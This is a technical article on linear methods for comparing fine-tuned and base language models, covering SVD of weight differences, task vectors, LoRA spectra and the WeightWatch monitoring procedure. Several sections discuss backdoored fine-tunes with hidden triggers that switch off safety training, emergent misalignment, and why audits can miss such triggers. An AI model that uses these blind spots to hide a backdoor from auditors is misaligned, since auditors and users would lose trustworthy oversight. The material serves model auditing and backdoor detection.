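# Comparing fine-tuned and base models with linear methods: singular vectors of weight differences, task vectors and affine maps between activations

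## What fine-tuning changes and the linear algebra needed to read it

Fine-tuning is additional training of an existing neural network. A developer takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on a smaller, more specific set, such as worked instructions, legal documents or conversations with human ratings. The result is a second model with the same design but somewhat different weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other, and much of the work on what fine-tuning does to a model begins with that subtraction.

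The base model is whichever model existed before the fine-tuning under study, so a chat model counts as the base if somebody has fine-tuned it again. Three linear methods compare the base model with its fine-tuned version. Singular value decomposition splits the difference between their weights into separate directions and ranks them by how much the weights changed along each. In task arithmetic, a researcher adds the whole difference to a model, or subtracts it, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. To fit an affine map, a researcher runs the same text through both models without changing their weights, and looks for a formula that predicts one model's internal states from the other's, in order to learn how the two correspond.

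### Weight matrices and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). From these it computes further vectors, layer by layer, and finally a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are called activations, and they depend on the input. The weights are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterward. Most weights are entries in matrices. A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns turns an activation a of n numbers into a vector Wa of m numbers, each a weighted sum of the numbers in a. For example, if W has the rows (3, 0) and (1, −1), it turns the activation (1, 2) into (3, −1).

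Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention blocks that carry information from one token position to another and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that transform each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these blocks are connected by the residual stream, a vector at each token position. Each block takes a linear projection of that vector as its input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

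The residual stream has no privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues put it. If we rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave the same way. Coordinate number 317 therefore need not mean anything in particular. It makes more sense to look for directions, which may mix all the coordinates, and linear algebra is the natural tool for finding them. But it is exact only for one matrix at a time. The blocks also contain nonlinear steps, and a change that looks small in one matrix can grow or vanish before it reaches the output.

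### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight may move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ stands for all the base model's parameters, and point out that the change contains as many numbers as the model itself, 175 billion in the case of GPT-3. For a single matrix the change is the weight difference:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured 168 of these matrices, seven per layer, in the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

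If the base and fine-tuned versions of a matrix receive the same activation a, their outputs differ by exactly ΔWa. In the running models the activations differ too, so the full difference in the matrix's output is ΔW·a_tuned + W_base·(a_tuned − a_base). The weight difference ΔW accounts for only the first term, and the second comes from changes in earlier layers.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu and colleagues, freezes W_base and trains two thin matrices, B (m × r) and A (r × n). The tuned matrix is W_base + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA and the constant α sets the scale. B starts at zero, so ΔW does too. Full fine-tuning trains mn numbers per matrix, while LoRA trains mr + rn, which is far fewer when r is small (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million,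 or under one per cent. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 set-up, which used r = 4 and adapted only the query and value matrices of the attention blocks, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

BA can have at most r independent directions, whatever the training data, whereas the update from a full fine-tune can have as many as the matrix's dimensions allow. If a developer publishes the two thin matrices separately, multiplying them gives ΔW without any subtraction. If the developer has merged their product into the weights, subtracting the base weights recovers it, up to rounding.

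### Singular values and stable rank

Nobody can read 16.8 million numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a weight difference as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ, both of length 1, and a strength σᵢ, called the singular value, which is never negative. By convention, the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. When a piece is applied to an activation a, the dot product vᵢ·a measures how far a points along vᵢ. This number is multiplied by σᵢ, and that much of uᵢ is added to the output. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) bases a monitoring tool called WeightWatch on the claim that the strongest pieces encode the main capabilities that fine-tuning introduced.

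Suppose a weight difference has just three singular values, 4, 1 and 1. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the sum of the squares of all its entries, and it always equals the sum of the squared singular values, here 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. The first direction holds 16/18 of that, or 89%. Stable rank is the same fraction turned upside down:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖²_F / σ₁² = 18/16 = 1.125

The ordinary rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, is 3. With singular values of 1, 1 and 1, both ranks would be 3. So a stable rank near 1 means that one direction dominates, however many weak ones there are. *MSign* (2026), a paper on unstable training, equivalently describes the most a matrix can stretch any activation as its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of its stable rank. In the first example, this is √18/√1.125 = 4, the largest singular value.

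The effect of ΔW depends on the text being processed as well as on the matrix, so a direction with a large share of the squared norm need not have a large share of the effect. In coordinates whose axes are the three input directions and the three output directions, the activation (1, 1, 1) produces a change of (4, 1, 1). The activation (0, 1, 1) produces a change of (0, 1, 1), with no contribution from the dominant direction, because the input has no component along it.

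Real updates are less tidy than the example. Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small models on 10,000 instruction examples and found that the top direction held, averaged over the matrices, 4.2% of the squared norm in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 8.3% in SmolLM2-360M. A share of 4.2% corresponds to a stable rank of about 24. In the difference between two random initializations of the Qwen model, which is pure noise, the top direction holds only 0.6%. The updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail holds most of the squared norm.

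The fine-tuning method also affects the structure of the weight change. *MultiLoRA* (2023) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B on the same data, using an SVD of ΔW. LoRA relied on a small group of singular vectors, while full fine-tuning spread its change more evenly. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of the whole tuned matrix, rather than those of ΔW, with those of the base matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, they found that LoRA had added strong singular vectors that resembled none in the base matrix, which they named intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never added them, and neither did LoRA on mathematics once r reached 2,048. These are older models, and Altaf's measurements qualify the contrast by showing that full fine-tuning also produces directions well above noise.

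### The whole difference as one vector

SVD works on one matrix at a time. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, instead string all of a model's parameters together into one long vector θ and define the task vector as

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Ilharco and colleagues then edit a model by the rule θ_new = θ + λτ, where the number λ sets the size of the change. Starting from the base model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and λ = 0.5 gives the weights halfway between the two. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, to values that no training run produced. If two parameters have the values (2, 5) in the base and (3, 4) after fine-tuning, τ is (1, −1), and λ = −1 gives (1, 6). Whether such a model still works has to be tested, and they choose λ by trying candidate values on held-out data.

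The task vector is one long vector containing every ΔW in the model, along with the parameters that are not in matrices. It does not record which entries belong to the same matrix, which SVD requires. Addition works entry by entry without that information, so a researcher can easily combine several fine-tunes by adding their task vectors to one base model. Their changes may conflict, and the resulting loss of performance is called interference.

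### Steering vectors, probes and affine maps

The other tools work on activations, usually the residual stream h at some chosen layer. A steering vector s is a direction that someone adds while the model runs, to make a behaviour more likely or, with a negative coefficient c, less likely:

h ↦ h + cs

A common way to obtain s is to average h over examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. One can also delete a direction u of length 1 by replacing h with h − (h·u)u, which has no component along u. Zhong and Raghunathan steer models in this way, using output directions of ΔW as u.

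A probe leaves the activation as it is and computes a score from it:

p(h) = w·h + b

A high score might indicate that a request is harmful or that a sentence is in French. Researchers often fit w and b by logistic regression on labelled examples. If a probe is accurate, h contains the information in linear form, but the model may not use it.

An affine map predicts a whole activation rather than a single score. For the comparison of two models it takes the form

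h_tuned ≈ Mh_base + b

where M is a matrix and b, now a vector, is an offset. Had fine-tuning changed nothing up to that layer, M could be the identity matrix and b zero. Had it moved every activation by the same amount, M could still be the identity, and b would be the size and direction of the move. A map that needs some other M points to stretching, rotation or mixing of directions, and whatever even the best map fails to predict is change that no affine formula captures. There is an older relative in model stitching, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, date to 2015: researchers plug the activations of one network into the middle of another through a translation layer and use the result to judge how similar the two are.

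### What each procedure requires

The procedures differ considerably in what an outsider needs to start. For comparison, the last row of the table covers probes and steering vectors within a single model.

| Procedure | Base weights | Matching architecture | Input text | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of ΔW | Yes | Yes | None for the decomposition | None |
| Adding or subtracting τ | Yes, to compute τ | Yes | Held-out data to choose λ | Only if the test of λ needs them |
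| Affine map between activations | Only to run the model and record its activations | No, M may be rectangular | Yes, the same text through both models | None for the fit |
| Probe or steering vector | No | Does not apply | Yes | Usually |

Two models need the same architecture for their weights to be subtracted, but the difference describes fine-tuning only if the tuned model descends from the base. It doesn't if the two networks started from different random weights, even when their shapes are identical. The entry for SVD covers only the decomposition. Using the directions as an alarm also requires a calibration set, which is a set of ordinary inputs used to learn the normal range of the measurement.

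### Model diffing and unpublished training data

Software engineers review a new version of a program through its diff, the list of lines that changed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that safety reviews could work similarly, with an auditor who has already examined one deployed model concentrating on how the next one differs. To the best of their knowledge, the idea of "model diffing" dates to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the internals of neural networks. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post describing the views of the team's leader, brought the phrase to a wider public the next year. Olah commented on the post that the account was pretty accurate.

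*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes model diffing as a way to compare models systematically in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model develops during training. A singular vector or an offset doesn't provide this until somebody works out what it represents. The post also describes an "auditing game" for measuring progress. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Researchers can run the same kind of test on language models with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour.

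Methods that start from the weights are useful to auditors because developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. Any of them could contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that switches off the model's safety training. Methods that rely on activations can find only what the auditor's text brings out, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no text that contains it.

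A handful of triggered examples may be too few. Zhong and Raghunathan tested principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, on a model with a known backdoor. PCA separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but failed when it contained 10. They also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations, where PCA's F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.695 to 0.038 when the share of positive examples dropped from 50% to 1%.

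An auditor can compute the weight difference ΔW without knowing the trigger, which makes it useful for this job. But the subtraction cancels whatever the base model already did, so an auditor who works from ΔW alone will find no trace of a backdoor that was already in the base weights and that fine-tuning left unchanged.

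## Computing the weight difference and reading its singular values

### Getting a clean subtraction

Decomposing a weight difference takes one line of code, but choosing which model to subtract takes more care because many public models have more than one ancestor. Klear-Reasoner-8B, for instance, was trained from Qwen3-8B-Base first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and then by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers of its own. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that the SFT stage left 0.6% of the stored weights unchanged, while the RL stage left 69.5% unchanged. Studying the RL stage requires subtracting the SFT checkpoint from the final model. Subtracting Qwen3-8B-Base instead would give the sum of both changes, and the SFT change would probably obscure the RL change.

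Sometimes the exact weights a model was fine-tuned from are not public. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) copied the embedding and output rows for two chat-formatting tokens from the instruction-tuned releases into two Qwen2.5 models before training a backdoor into them. Subtracting the public base from these models would make the copied rows look like part of the backdoor training.

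A rough check on the choice of base is the relative weight change:

ρ = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W_base‖_F

Two unrelated matrices of equal norm give a ρ of about √2, or 1.41, so a value near that is a reason to check again that the fine-tuned model came from the base model. It doesn't prove that the models are unrelated, because fine-tuning can also produce a high ρ. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.06 for a weather model fine-tuned at its original resolution, but 1.33 for attention matrices and 1.45 for MLP matrices after fully fine-tuning CROMA, a satellite-image model, on a new kind of data.

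The analyst then pairs the tensors (the stored arrays of weights) by name and compares their shapes. If the developer added tokens to the vocabulary, the embedding table has extra rows with no counterpart in the base. Some file formats also store matrices transposed, which swaps input and output directions. If the embedding, output and normalization layers are identical in both models but the other layers differ, this suggests that the analyst has the right base and that the developer used adapters. In the RL experiment described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, LoRA left those three kinds of layers identical to the base bit for bit, while full fine-tuning changed them.

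Rounding can hide small weight changes because most checkpoints come in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the example of a stored weight of 0.01, which has to move by roughly 0.01/256, or 4 × 10⁻⁵, before its bf16 value changes. One training step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ moves it by about 3 × 10⁻⁶, less than a tenth of that. Mixed-precision training adds up such steps in a 32-bit copy of the weights, but a 16-bit release contains only the rounded total. Converting both checkpoints to 32-bit before subtracting avoids more rounding error but can't restore what the developer's rounding removed, so the 32-bit copy is better wherever one exists.

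Rounding also makes the share of weights that changed depend on the threshold for counting a change. Zhu and colleagues count a bf16 weight as unchanged if its base and fine-tuned values differ by no more than a thousandth of the larger one, which in this format means they are exactly equal. *What Broke & Why* used a threshold of 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights, and by that standard no weight changed in either its LoRA run or its full fine-tuning run.

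### What to record for each matrix

A useful record of each ΔW consists of its Frobenius norm, ρ, its stable rank, and its largest singular values with their left and right singular vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions per matrix. Keeping that many is reasonable because, in one poisoned model they studied, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

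Singular vectors are not unique, which complicates comparisons between them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* that flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so a cosine similarity of −1 between two singular vectors is as good a match as +1. When two singular values are equal, the corresponding vectors can also be replaced by any rotated pair in the same plane, so only the plane is uniquely determined.

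Many papers report effective rank instead of stable rank. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1, and it gives a soft count of the directions in use. Some papers square the singular values before scaling them and others don't, so effective ranks from different papers are often not comparable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) square them in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, while Turkoglu and colleagues do not. For the earlier example with singular values of 4, 1 and 1, whose stable rank is 1.125, the effective rank is 1.53 with squaring and 2.38 without.

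### Which matrices, and which side of them

Attention-output and MLP down-projection matrices add their output directly to the residual stream. Each left singular vector u of their ΔW is therefore a direction in the stream (3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B), and an analyst can compare it with steering vectors, probes, or directions from other layers. The corresponding right singular vector v is a direction in the matrix's input, which consists of the attention heads' outputs or the MLP's hidden activations. It is the input pattern that the change responds to, so the larger v·a is for an input a, the more of u ΔW adds to the stream.

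The query, key, value and MLP up-projection matrices take a normalized copy of the residual stream as input, so v rather than u is the direction to compare across layers, and u lies inside the block. Masiak and colleagues note that adapters on these matrices affect the stream only indirectly, through the frozen attention or MLP computation that follows.

Zhong and Raghunathan decompose only the two kinds of matrix that write directly to the residual stream. This gives a convenient set of directions to monitor, but it leaves out changes to the query and key matrices, which determine the attention pattern.

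### Why an update can have rank one

Suppose that training changes a single matrix W, and that every step uses the same activation a. The matrix's output is y = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, that is, how much the loss would rise per unit increase in each output. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only through yᵢ, and in proportion to aⱼ, so its gradient is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is then the outer product gaᵀ, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds −ηgaᵀ to W. After T steps,

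ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)aᵀ

The vector g differs from step to step, but every term shares the factor aᵀ, so the total has rank one however long training goes on, or rank zero if the gradients sum to zero. In the rank-one case, the right singular vector is a and the left singular vector is the negative of the summed gradients, both scaled to length 1. The singular value is η‖g₁ + … + g_T‖‖a‖.

For example, suppose the training example is a = (3, 4), the learning rate is η = 0.1, and two steps have gradients g₁ = (1, −1) and g₂ = (−1, −1). The gradients sum to (0, −2), so ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its only nonzero singular value is 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1, with output direction u = (0, 1) and input direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which is the training example divided by its length, 5.

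The rank of ΔW can rise to the number of linearly independent activations. Ten thousand training examples easily supply enough of these to give any weight matrix a full-rank update. The update from a full fine-tune still has a few strong directions to the extent that the activations resemble one another and the errors point in similar directions.

The optimizer also affects the singular values and vectors of ΔW. Adam, a common choice for fine-tuning, rescales each entry of the gradient separately. With one fixed input, ΔW still has rank one (ignoring a tiny constant in Adam's denominator), but its input direction becomes the normalized vector of the signs of a's entries, here (1, 1)/√2 instead of (0.6, 0.8). With several inputs, the rescaling can raise the rank. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, adds a term to ΔW that is proportional to the base matrix and unrelated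 to the training data.

### Weighting the directions by the data

Ranking directions by singular value ignores how large their input components usually are. A direction with singular value 4 and a typical input component of 0.1 changes the output by 0.4, while one with singular value 1 and a typical input component of 2 changes it by 2. The first direction ranks higher, although the second contributes more to the fine-tune's effect on ordinary text.

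To rank directions by their effect on a given set of texts, one needs the average squared change in the matrix's output over those texts. Let C be the second-moment matrix of the activations, the average of aaᵀ, recorded in the tuned model. Then

average of ‖ΔWa‖² = trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = ‖ΔW C^½‖²_F

where C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. The right-hand side is the squared Frobenius norm of a new matrix, so its SVD splits the average effect into separate parts:

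ΔW C^½ = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each pᵢ is an output direction, as before, and sᵢ² is the mean squared change along it. The dot product of an activation a with ΔWᵀpᵢ measures how strongly a triggers part i. Keeping the first k parts gives the k-direction approximation of the output change with the least squared error on those texts. In the example, if the two input components are uncorrelated and have root-mean-square sizes 0.1 and 2, the weighted strengths are 0.4 and 2, so the order reverses. If C is the identity matrix, the weighted and unweighted decompositions agree.

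Data weighting makes the ranking depend on the texts, so it can miss a behaviour of which the auditor has no example. If a backdoor direction responds only to a trigger phrase that never occurs in the sample, the component along v stays close to zero, and weighting pushes that direction towards the bottom of the list. An auditor can compute both rankings and look for directions that are strong without weighting but weak with it. Training built up these directions, but ordinary text hardly activates them. Some will be harmless leftovers of training.

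### LoRA's two factors have no unique basis

With a LoRA adapter it is tempting to skip the SVD and interpret the columns of B and the rows of A directly. But training fixes only their product. As Masiak and colleagues write out, for any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so BM⁻¹ and MA are equally valid factors of the same update. With r = 2, the update is b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ, and one can rewrite it as b₁(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + (b₂ − b₁)a₂ᵀ. The model behaves identically, yet somebody who reads meaning into the second column of B would interpret b₂ in one case and b₂ − b₁ in the other.

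The product BA doesn't have this ambiguity, and its SVD gives a unique set of directions, except for sign flips and ties between singular values. The SVD can be computed without building the full matrix. QR factorization writes B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A, where each Q has perpendicular columns of length 1. The small r × r matrix R_B R_Aᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as BA. Multiplying its left singular vectors by Q_B and its right singular vectors by Q_A gives the directions for BA. The scale factor α/r then multiplies every singular value.

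One can also remove the ambiguity during training. Masiak and colleagues' method, TopKLoRA, computes the adapter's r intermediate numbers, sets negative ones to zero, and keeps only the k largest for each token. With these steps, the only changes to A and B that preserve the adapter's behaviour are reordering and a common rescaling, so each row of A and its matching column of B form a unit worth interpreting. In their backdoored models, switching off a small set of these units removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out triggered prompts.

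### Spectra under LoRA, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A LoRA update may use far fewer directions than its configured rank r allows. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, fine-tuned the MLP down-projections of Qwen2.5-0.5B with r = 896, the maximum for these matrices. The average effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values, was 361, or 40% of the maximum. This fraction falls as r grows, so a large configured rank is a poor guide to how spread out the update is.

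Under full fine-tuning, how widely the weight update spreads across singular directions depends on the task. Turkoglu and colleagues measure this spread by dividing effective rank by the largest rank possible. In the weather model Aurora, fine-tuning at the original resolution gave 0.15 for attention matrices and 0.14 for MLP matrices, while adapting the model to a finer grid gave 0.53 and 0.76. MLP updates spread over more directions than attention updates in all 38 pairs of model and dataset in their main comparison. Turkoglu and colleagues studied vision and Earth-observation models, but they cite the same difference between MLP and attention updates in fully fine-tuned language models.

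RL generally makes smaller changes than SFT. Zhu and colleagues compared published checkpoints:

| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Method | Weights unchanged in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | RL | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL | 69.5% |
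| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RL | 68.3% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, since both models start from the same base and perform about equally well on mathematics. But much of the sparsity comes from rounding. It largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which made more of the steps large enough to change a stored value. The size of the weight change also depends on whether training uses an adapter. In the RL runs in *What Broke & Why*, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning.

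A sparse update need not have low rank. For example, a diagonal matrix has few nonzero entries, but if its diagonal entries are all equal and nonzero, its singular values are also equal and it has full rank. Zhu and colleagues also found that five RL runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. For one layer's query matrix, the overlap was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Because the base model partly determines which weights change, an auditor should be cautious about treating the location of a change as evidence about the training data.

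Liu and colleagues trained eight Llama and Qwen models on school and competition mathematics, using the same adapter configuration (LoRA with r = 16) for each training method. Under RL, the effective rank of ΔW fell during training at every learning rate they tried, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³. Under SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ it began to rise after about 25 steps. That middle range also gave the best results for the models that benefited from SFT.

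To find the cause, Liu and colleagues moved from SFT to RL one change at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers instead of reference answers gave the same pattern as SFT. The pattern changed when they subtracted the average reward of all the answers to the same question. If one answer in four is correct, the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the wrong answers also affect the weights. With this step, the spectrum narrowed as it does in full RL, and generating fresh answers during training made little further difference. In a simplified mathematical model, they trace this to two competing effects: consistent gradients strengthen a few directions, and noise in the gradients spreads strength over many. Subtracting the average weakens the second effect more than the first. The difference between SFT and RL spectra therefore comes partly from differences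 in learning rate and in how answers are weighted, and one can't reliably infer the training method from the spectrum of an unknown adapter.

### Comparing the two full matrices instead

Several well-known results come from decomposing W_base and W_tuned separately, rather than decomposing ΔW, and checking whether the singular vectors have moved. The two methods can give very different results. If W_base is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and fine-tuning adds 5 to the first entry, ΔW has one strong direction, but the singular vectors of the full matrix don't change. If the entries are instead 1.01 and 1, and fine-tuning adds 0.02 to the second, ΔW is tiny, but the two singular vectors swap places in the ranking, so comparing the top singular vectors of the two models gives a similarity of zero.

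Zhu and colleagues use standard perturbation theory to bound how much an update ΔW can change a matrix's singular values and vectors. No singular value can change by more than ‖ΔW‖₂, the largest singular value of ΔW. If the update is much smaller than the gap between the kth and next singular values of the base matrix, the sine of the angle by which the top k directions rotate is at most about ‖ΔW‖₂ divided by that gap. Where singular values are close together, even a small update can rotate the vectors a long way.

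The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues described in 2024 belong to this second kind of analysis. They compare each of the ten strongest singular vectors of the tuned matrix with every singular vector of the base matrix, and count it as an intruder if its highest cosine similarity is below a chosen threshold. A vector can fall below the threshold even though the base vectors span the whole space, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them. Intruders appeared in LLaMA2-7B models tuned with LoRA at ranks up to at least 256. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of the strongest intruders after training, the models recovered much of what they had forgotten from pre-training and lost little performance on the new task.

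Sawada and Goyal's results (2026) weaken the idea that intruders distinguish LoRA from other methods or explain forgetting by themselves. Instead of counting intruders among the top ten singular vectors, they measured the share of singular-value mass on directions without a strong counterpart in the base matrix. Every method that learned their mixed training data well, including full training of the same matrices, put most of its mass on such directions. Adding a penalty that spreads a LoRA update over more directions hardly changed this share (0.97 with the penalty, 0.96 without), but the models forgot far less. At one setting of the penalty, perplexity on Wikipedia-style text was 14.65, compared with 19.6 without it (lower is better).

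Findings conflict on how far fine-tuning rotates the base model's leading singular vectors. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions and found that the top singular vectors became nearly orthogonal to those of the base model, while the lower ones were well preserved. Yu and colleagues found that, across language and vision models, the leading vectors were stable and the lower ones moved more. When they restored the original singular vectors in BERT, an older and much smaller language model, but kept the tuned singular values, performance barely dropped. Both teams compare vectors at the same position in the ranking, which can hide similarity, as in the swap above, but can't create it. The stability that Yu and colleagues report is therefore the safer finding, although real differences in the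 models or update sizes could also explain some of the conflict. Comparing whole subspaces avoids the problem of swaps, and Turkoglu and colleagues do this with the top 32 directions.

Papers also disagree about whether SFT and RL rotate the singular vectors differently. Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotated the leading subspaces of the base matrices and left the singular values almost unchanged, while SFT caused much larger rotations. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT and RL rotate the vectors in virtually the same way, by 25 to 30 degrees for the leading ones and up to 90 degrees in the tail. Its evidence is weaker because its angles are sorted from smallest to largest by construction, so a rising curve doesn't show that the strongest vectors moved least. The preprint also still contains drafting notes.

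Liu and colleagues find that, at small learning rates, the singular vectors of ΔW rotate faster between training steps under RL than under SFT. A small update can change direction freely during training while the much larger base matrix keeps its leading directions, so this finding is not a third position alongside the other two.

### Rank-one adapters and the onset of misbehaviour

An adapter with r = 1 avoids the ambiguity in direction of LoRA's factors. The matrix M is then a single number, which can stretch one vector and shrink the other but can't rotate either. Researchers can therefore track the vectors' directions through training and check whether they change when the model's behaviour does.

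They have done so for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a rank-one adapter can produce the effect, with a sharp transition during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the set-up on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained a rank-one adapter on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and saved it every five steps. For an adapter vector v at step t, they measured rotation as

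cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

This equals −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it reverses direction.

Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200 of the initial risky phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. No such spike appeared in the later phases, even though the behaviour changed again. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse. The test covers one model and one dataset, and an automated judge scored the answers. The comparison may also mix two runs, since the rotation curve comes from the rank-one adapter but the misalignment scores shown beside it are labelled as rank-32.

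Even if the result replicated perfectly, the measure could miss changes in the model's behavior because it tracks only changes in the vector's direction. A rank-one vector that grows steadily in a fixed direction scores −1 throughout, but the model's answers can still change abruptly once the added vector is large enough, because the rest of the network is nonlinear.

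## Using singular vectors to flag inputs and name behaviours

To connect a singular vector of ΔW to the model's behaviour, one can run text through the fine-tuned model and record which inputs push its activations unusually far along that vector. An operator can use this measurement to flag inputs automatically, and an auditor can read the most extreme inputs and try to name what they have in common.

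### A precursor in safety training

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues examined which inputs the weight difference ΔW from safety training acts on. ΔW maps to zero any part of an activation that is perpendicular to all of ΔW's right singular vectors with nonzero singular values. Activations from unsafe requests had a larger component along those vectors than activations from safe requests, so ΔW changed the processing of unsafe requests more. Jain and colleagues attribute this to a few of the strongest directions. The pattern was clearer at larger learning rates and under stronger training methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

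If ΔW acts mainly on unsafe inputs, enlarging it should strengthen refusals without changing other answers. Jain and colleagues found this for supervised safety fine-tuning, the less effective of their training methods. When they moved the weights further along ΔW than training had, the model became more robust to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) and maintained its performance on safe inputs. But they knew what the fine-tuning was for and could sort their test inputs into safe and unsafe, and an auditor of somebody else's model often has neither advantage.

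### WeightWatch step by step

WeightWatch, which Zhong and Raghunathan released in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, applies the same idea to fine-tunes of unknown purpose. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for the attention-output matrix and the MLP down-projection matrix, and compute the SVD of each difference.
2. Keep the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer.
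3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the residual stream h after the layer and each of that layer's directions u, which is h·u/‖h‖ because u has length 1. Record the lowest and highest values seen for each direction.
4. Do the same for each new input, and flag it if any token falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01.
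5. Widen the range to include the new value. Alternatively, in steering mode, leave the range as it is and delete the suspicious direction u from h before the next layer.

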